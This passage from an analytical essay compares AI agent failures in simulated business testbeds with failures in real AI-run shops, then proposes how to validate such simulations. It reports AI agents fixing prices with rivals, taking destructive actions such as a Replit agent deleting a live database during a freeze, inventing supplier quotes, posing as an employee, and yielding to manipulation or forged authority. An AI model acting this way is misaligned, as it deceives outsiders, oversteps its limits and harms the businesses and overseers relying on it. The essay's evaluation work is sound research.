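| Simulation first | Buying stock it couldn't use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering with goods in storage | Candles, toilet seat covers, eggs without a stove |
| Simulation first | Deceiving outsiders to gain an advantage | Invented quotes from other suppliers | Posing as an employee on a licence application |
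| Real use only | Yielding to persuasion or forged authority | – | Free stock, false board papers, MacBooks for $5 |
| Real use only | Losing track of staff or staff rules | – | No staff on opening day, a forgotten attendance policy |
| Real use only | Missing a law that nobody had mentioned | – | The onion contract, pay below the minimum wage |
| Simulation only | Ceasing to trade altogether | Every model in the 2025 test | No reported case |
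| Simulation only | Fixing prices with rivals | Several Claude models | No rival agents to agree with |
| Simulation only | Refusing refunds that customers deserved | Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 | No reported case; Seymour Cash tripled refunds |

The three failures that appeared first in simulation only loosely match the later ones in real operation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's surplus stock counted towards its score, so few readers would have taken it as a warning about candles. Categories as broad as "deceiving outsiders" also let an analyst who already knows the outcome match almost any pair of events.

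Most of the failures seen only in real use involved something the simulation lacked. In the original Vending-Bench, customers couldn't bargain and there were no employees to schedule. A simulation with these features might have provoked the same failures. But simulated customers tend to be more cooperative than real ones, so letting them bargain might not have been enough.

Refunds are the most worrying row because the simulated and real agents made opposite errors. A firm relying on the Arena results would guard against an agent that keeps customers' money, but the agent managing Anthropic's shops gave too much back. The simulated agents were newer and knew that their customers weren't real, and either difference could explain the contrast.

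### Why the two sides are hard to compare

The agents in the table rarely had the same model or scaffold in simulation as in real operation. Luna ran on Sonnet 4.6 and Mona on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while most of the simulated lies and cartels came from Opus and Fable models. The real shops also had Slack, security cameras and, later, sales software, which the original Vending-Bench lacked. Any of these differences could explain why a failure appears only in simulation or only in real operation.

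People also prevented some of the damage in the real shops. Reviewers stopped the $5 MacBooks and an email offering to license algorithms from MIT, and an employee stopped the onion contract. Luna enforced its attendance policy only after a reminder. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, Luna writes that it makes most of its dozens of daily decisions without human input but consults "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy, though an agent's account of its own independence is weak evidence. The shops' results reflect the work of both agents and people, while a simulated agent in Vending-Bench gets no such help.

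Publicity had the opposite effect. Andon Labs reports that people usually tried to fool its agents several times a day at each location, and acknowledges that this makes the tests somewhat less realistic. An ordinary office would probably have fewer people willing to write 140 messages for a free snack, but it might have a few with more to gain. The newsroom test therefore shows that these agents could be manipulated, but not how often they would be in an ordinary office.

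Andon Labs built the simulation, runs the shops and supplies most of the stories from both. Barmann (2026) says in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Andon Market has no clear purpose except to market the company. Backlund told Observer that he also wants people to see how capable the agents are. Neither motive makes the accounts false, and the company has been open about embarrassing failures. But a blog post is more likely to include an amusing mistake with eggs than a misfiled invoice, so the published cases may be a poor guide to which failures are common.

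### From the shops back to the simulation

Andon Labs based the dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests in the Vending-Bench 2 simulation on its experience with real vending machines.

Including problems that its designers had already met makes Vending-Bench 2 more realistic, but it also makes it harder to claim that the simulation predicts failures. If an agent overpays a dishonest supplier in the simulation, it has reproduced a known problem. Testing the simulation's predictions requires failures that the designers didn't know about when they built it, or shops that they opened afterward.

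Petersson's talk describes a test built directly from an incident in real operation. A radio station run by Gemini had played a song strongly associated with Nazi marches after someone requested it. Andon Labs copied the station's history up to the request and had each of four models respond 25 times. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of its trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it.

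The copy turned a single event into a rate that evaluators can compare between models, though 25 refusals in a row don't rule out a rate as high as 11%. Petersson also reports that agents show far fewer signs of recognising a simulation in such a copy, especially during the first few turns. The method therefore suits decisions made at a single moment. If the copy ran for months, its customers would all be simulated, and the problems of simulated runs would return.

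### Incidents in ordinary businesses

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database while doing real software work for a founder. The testbeds probably would not have shown this failure beforehand. Vending-Bench and Emergence World have no production database to delete. TheAgentCompany involves real software development, but its checkpoints test the requested work, and the reset would restore anything the agent had destroyed.

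The database sandboxes that Kaya and colleagues built come much closer to the Replit case, because agents there could permanently erase a company's records and the evaluator would see the loss. To reproduce it, an evaluator would also need to impose a freeze and give the agent a reason to break it, such as an error that it could fix by rebuilding the database. Such a test could show that the failure is possible, but to estimate how likely it was at Replit, the evaluator would need to know how many other sessions ended safely during a freeze.

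Luna's forgotten policy is a useful case from 2026, although Andon Market is an experiment. None of the simulations in the table would have provoked this failure, because they have no employees who arrive late. YC-Bench has employees but no rules of conduct for the agent to write and enforce. OfficeTown is better suited because decisions there persist. An evaluator could have the agent write an attendance policy in the first month and then make a simulated employee late for most shifts in the fourth. A program could easily detect the failure by comparing the agent's response with the policy it wrote. The test would take little effort, but an evaluator would have to anticipate the failure to include it.

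Collections of past incidents could supply ideas for many such tests. Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents, and an evaluator could try to rebuild a random sample of them in a testbed to measure how many known failures it can provoke. This measure would be generous, because anyone who rebuilds an incident already knows which rule, file or employee to include. The collections also mix different kinds of case. For example, the AI Incident Database lists the newsroom's vending machine, where journalists were invited to cause trouble.

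### How a validation study would work

A fair test of how well a simulated company predicts real failures has to begin before the agent is deployed. The evaluator runs the simulation and publishes a list of every kind of failure the results predict, with an estimated frequency for each. Each prediction should be specific enough that real operation could show it to be wrong, such as "the agent will issue refunds above the limit in 1% of complaints" rather than "the agent may make financial errors".

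The firm then runs a limited pilot with the same model, scaffold and instructions. The agent might have a low spending limit and access to only one department's records. Auditors look for failures of every kind, ideally without having seen the predictions, because people tend to find the failures they expect. Other reviewers, who have no stake in the simulation, decide which real failures match a prediction.

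Two fractions summarise the result:

recall = real failures that the simulation predicted / all real failures

precision = predictions that came true / all predictions

As a hypothetical example, suppose the simulation predicts 24 kinds of failure and the pilot reveals 12, eight of which the simulation had predicted. Recall is 8/12, or 67%, and precision is 8/24, or 33%. With only 12 kinds of failure observed in the pilot, recall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 90%.

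The low precision may understate how accurate the simulation's predictions were. Suppose six of the 16 unfulfilled predictions involved payments above the pilot's spending limit. The pilot couldn't test these, and without them precision rises to 8/18, or 44%. Other unfulfilled predictions may describe real but rare mistakes. If the agent makes a certain mistake in one job out of 500, a pilot of 500 jobs still has a 37% chance of never showing it (0.998^500 ≈ 0.37). A reviewer can use the published frequencies to check whether the pilot was long enough to expect at least a few cases.

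Recall can also make the simulation look too good if the failures it missed were the expensive ones. If the 12 kinds of failure cost the firm $12,000 in total, and the four unpredicted kinds account for $9,000 of that, the simulation predicted two-thirds of the kinds but only a quarter of the cost.

The study also needs a baseline. The firm could ask experienced managers to write 24 predictions of their own without seeing the simulation. If they predicted six of the 12 failures, the simulation's eight would be a small advantage that could easily be due to chance. A second pilot at another firm would help more than a longer pilot at the first firm, because the main uncertainty is whether the simulation works for organisations that its designers haven't seen.

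### What a limited pilot can miss

The safeguards that make a pilot acceptable also hide the agent's failures. If a reviewer stops an agent from selling a MacBook for $5, the accounts will show no loss, although the agent made a serious mistake. Auditors should therefore count attempted actions as well as completed ones. Blocking the sale also prevents any later errors it would have caused, so a closely supervised pilot provides little evidence about compounding failures.

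One way to limit the danger is to let the agent read the firm's real messages and record what it would do, while the staff carry on as usual. This is safe and produces many comparisons with human decisions. However, the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its decisions. If it decides to order 6,000 napkins, the next day's records still show the sensible order that the staff placed.

Monitoring can also miss failures. Andon Labs uses language models to monitor its agents in real time, but to save money it gives each model only a short stretch of messages. These monitors often can't determine whether a statement is true, so the company also uses a model to search longer histories afterwards. In a pilot with only real-time monitoring, a failure such as Luna's might look like a series of polite warnings to an employee.

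A pilot also affects people outside the firm. Willison (2026) objects that Mona took up the time of suppliers and the police, who had never agreed to take part. Mona sent suppliers several emails marked "EMERGENCY" to correct its own orders, and applied for an outdoor seating permit with its own sketch of a street it had never seen. Willison proposes that a person approve any action that affects outsiders. This rule is reasonable for a pilot if the auditors also see the drafts the person rejected.

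Andon Labs protects the shop's workers by employing them itself and guaranteeing their pay. According to its announcement, quoted by Fortune (2026), this means nobody's livelihood depends "on an AI's judgment alone". A firm that let an agent manage existing employees would need a similar guarantee before it could treat a wrongful dismissal as only a test result.

### The nearest study so far

Nobody seems to have published a validation study of this kind for agents that work in an organisation for weeks. The closest is the work by Williams and colleagues on ChatGPT conversations, which has several of the necessary features. For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered their hypotheses and fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real results. To check recall, they also searched the real conversations for kinds of misbehaviour missing from their list and found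 none.

Across three releases, 60 predicted rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones on a logarithmic scale. This is impressive, but it partly reflects how much the rates differ between categories. A forecaster who knows that one kind of misbehaviour is usually a hundred times as common as another can achieve a high correlation without foreseeing any change. The previous model's rates are therefore an important baseline, and the method did no better than that baseline overall.

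The same automated graders judged the simulated and the real conversations. This keeps the comparison consistent, but if the graders overlook a kind of harm, it would be missing from both sides and the forecast would still look accurate. A firm could get a separate count from customer complaints and corrections in its accounts.

The evidence for agents is thinner. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repeat coding tasks it had already done for OpenAI's employees, with another model simulating the tools. OpenAI describes the rates of misconduct in the simulation as "just about" within the error bars of the real ones. This is a useful test of the simulator because, unlike the comparison between Vending-Bench and the shops, it keeps the model the same and changes only the environment. But it reproduces a past result rather than predicting a new one. The researchers also forecast how GPT-5.5 would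 behave in the same setting, but their main results don't compare that forecast with the model's behavior in later use.
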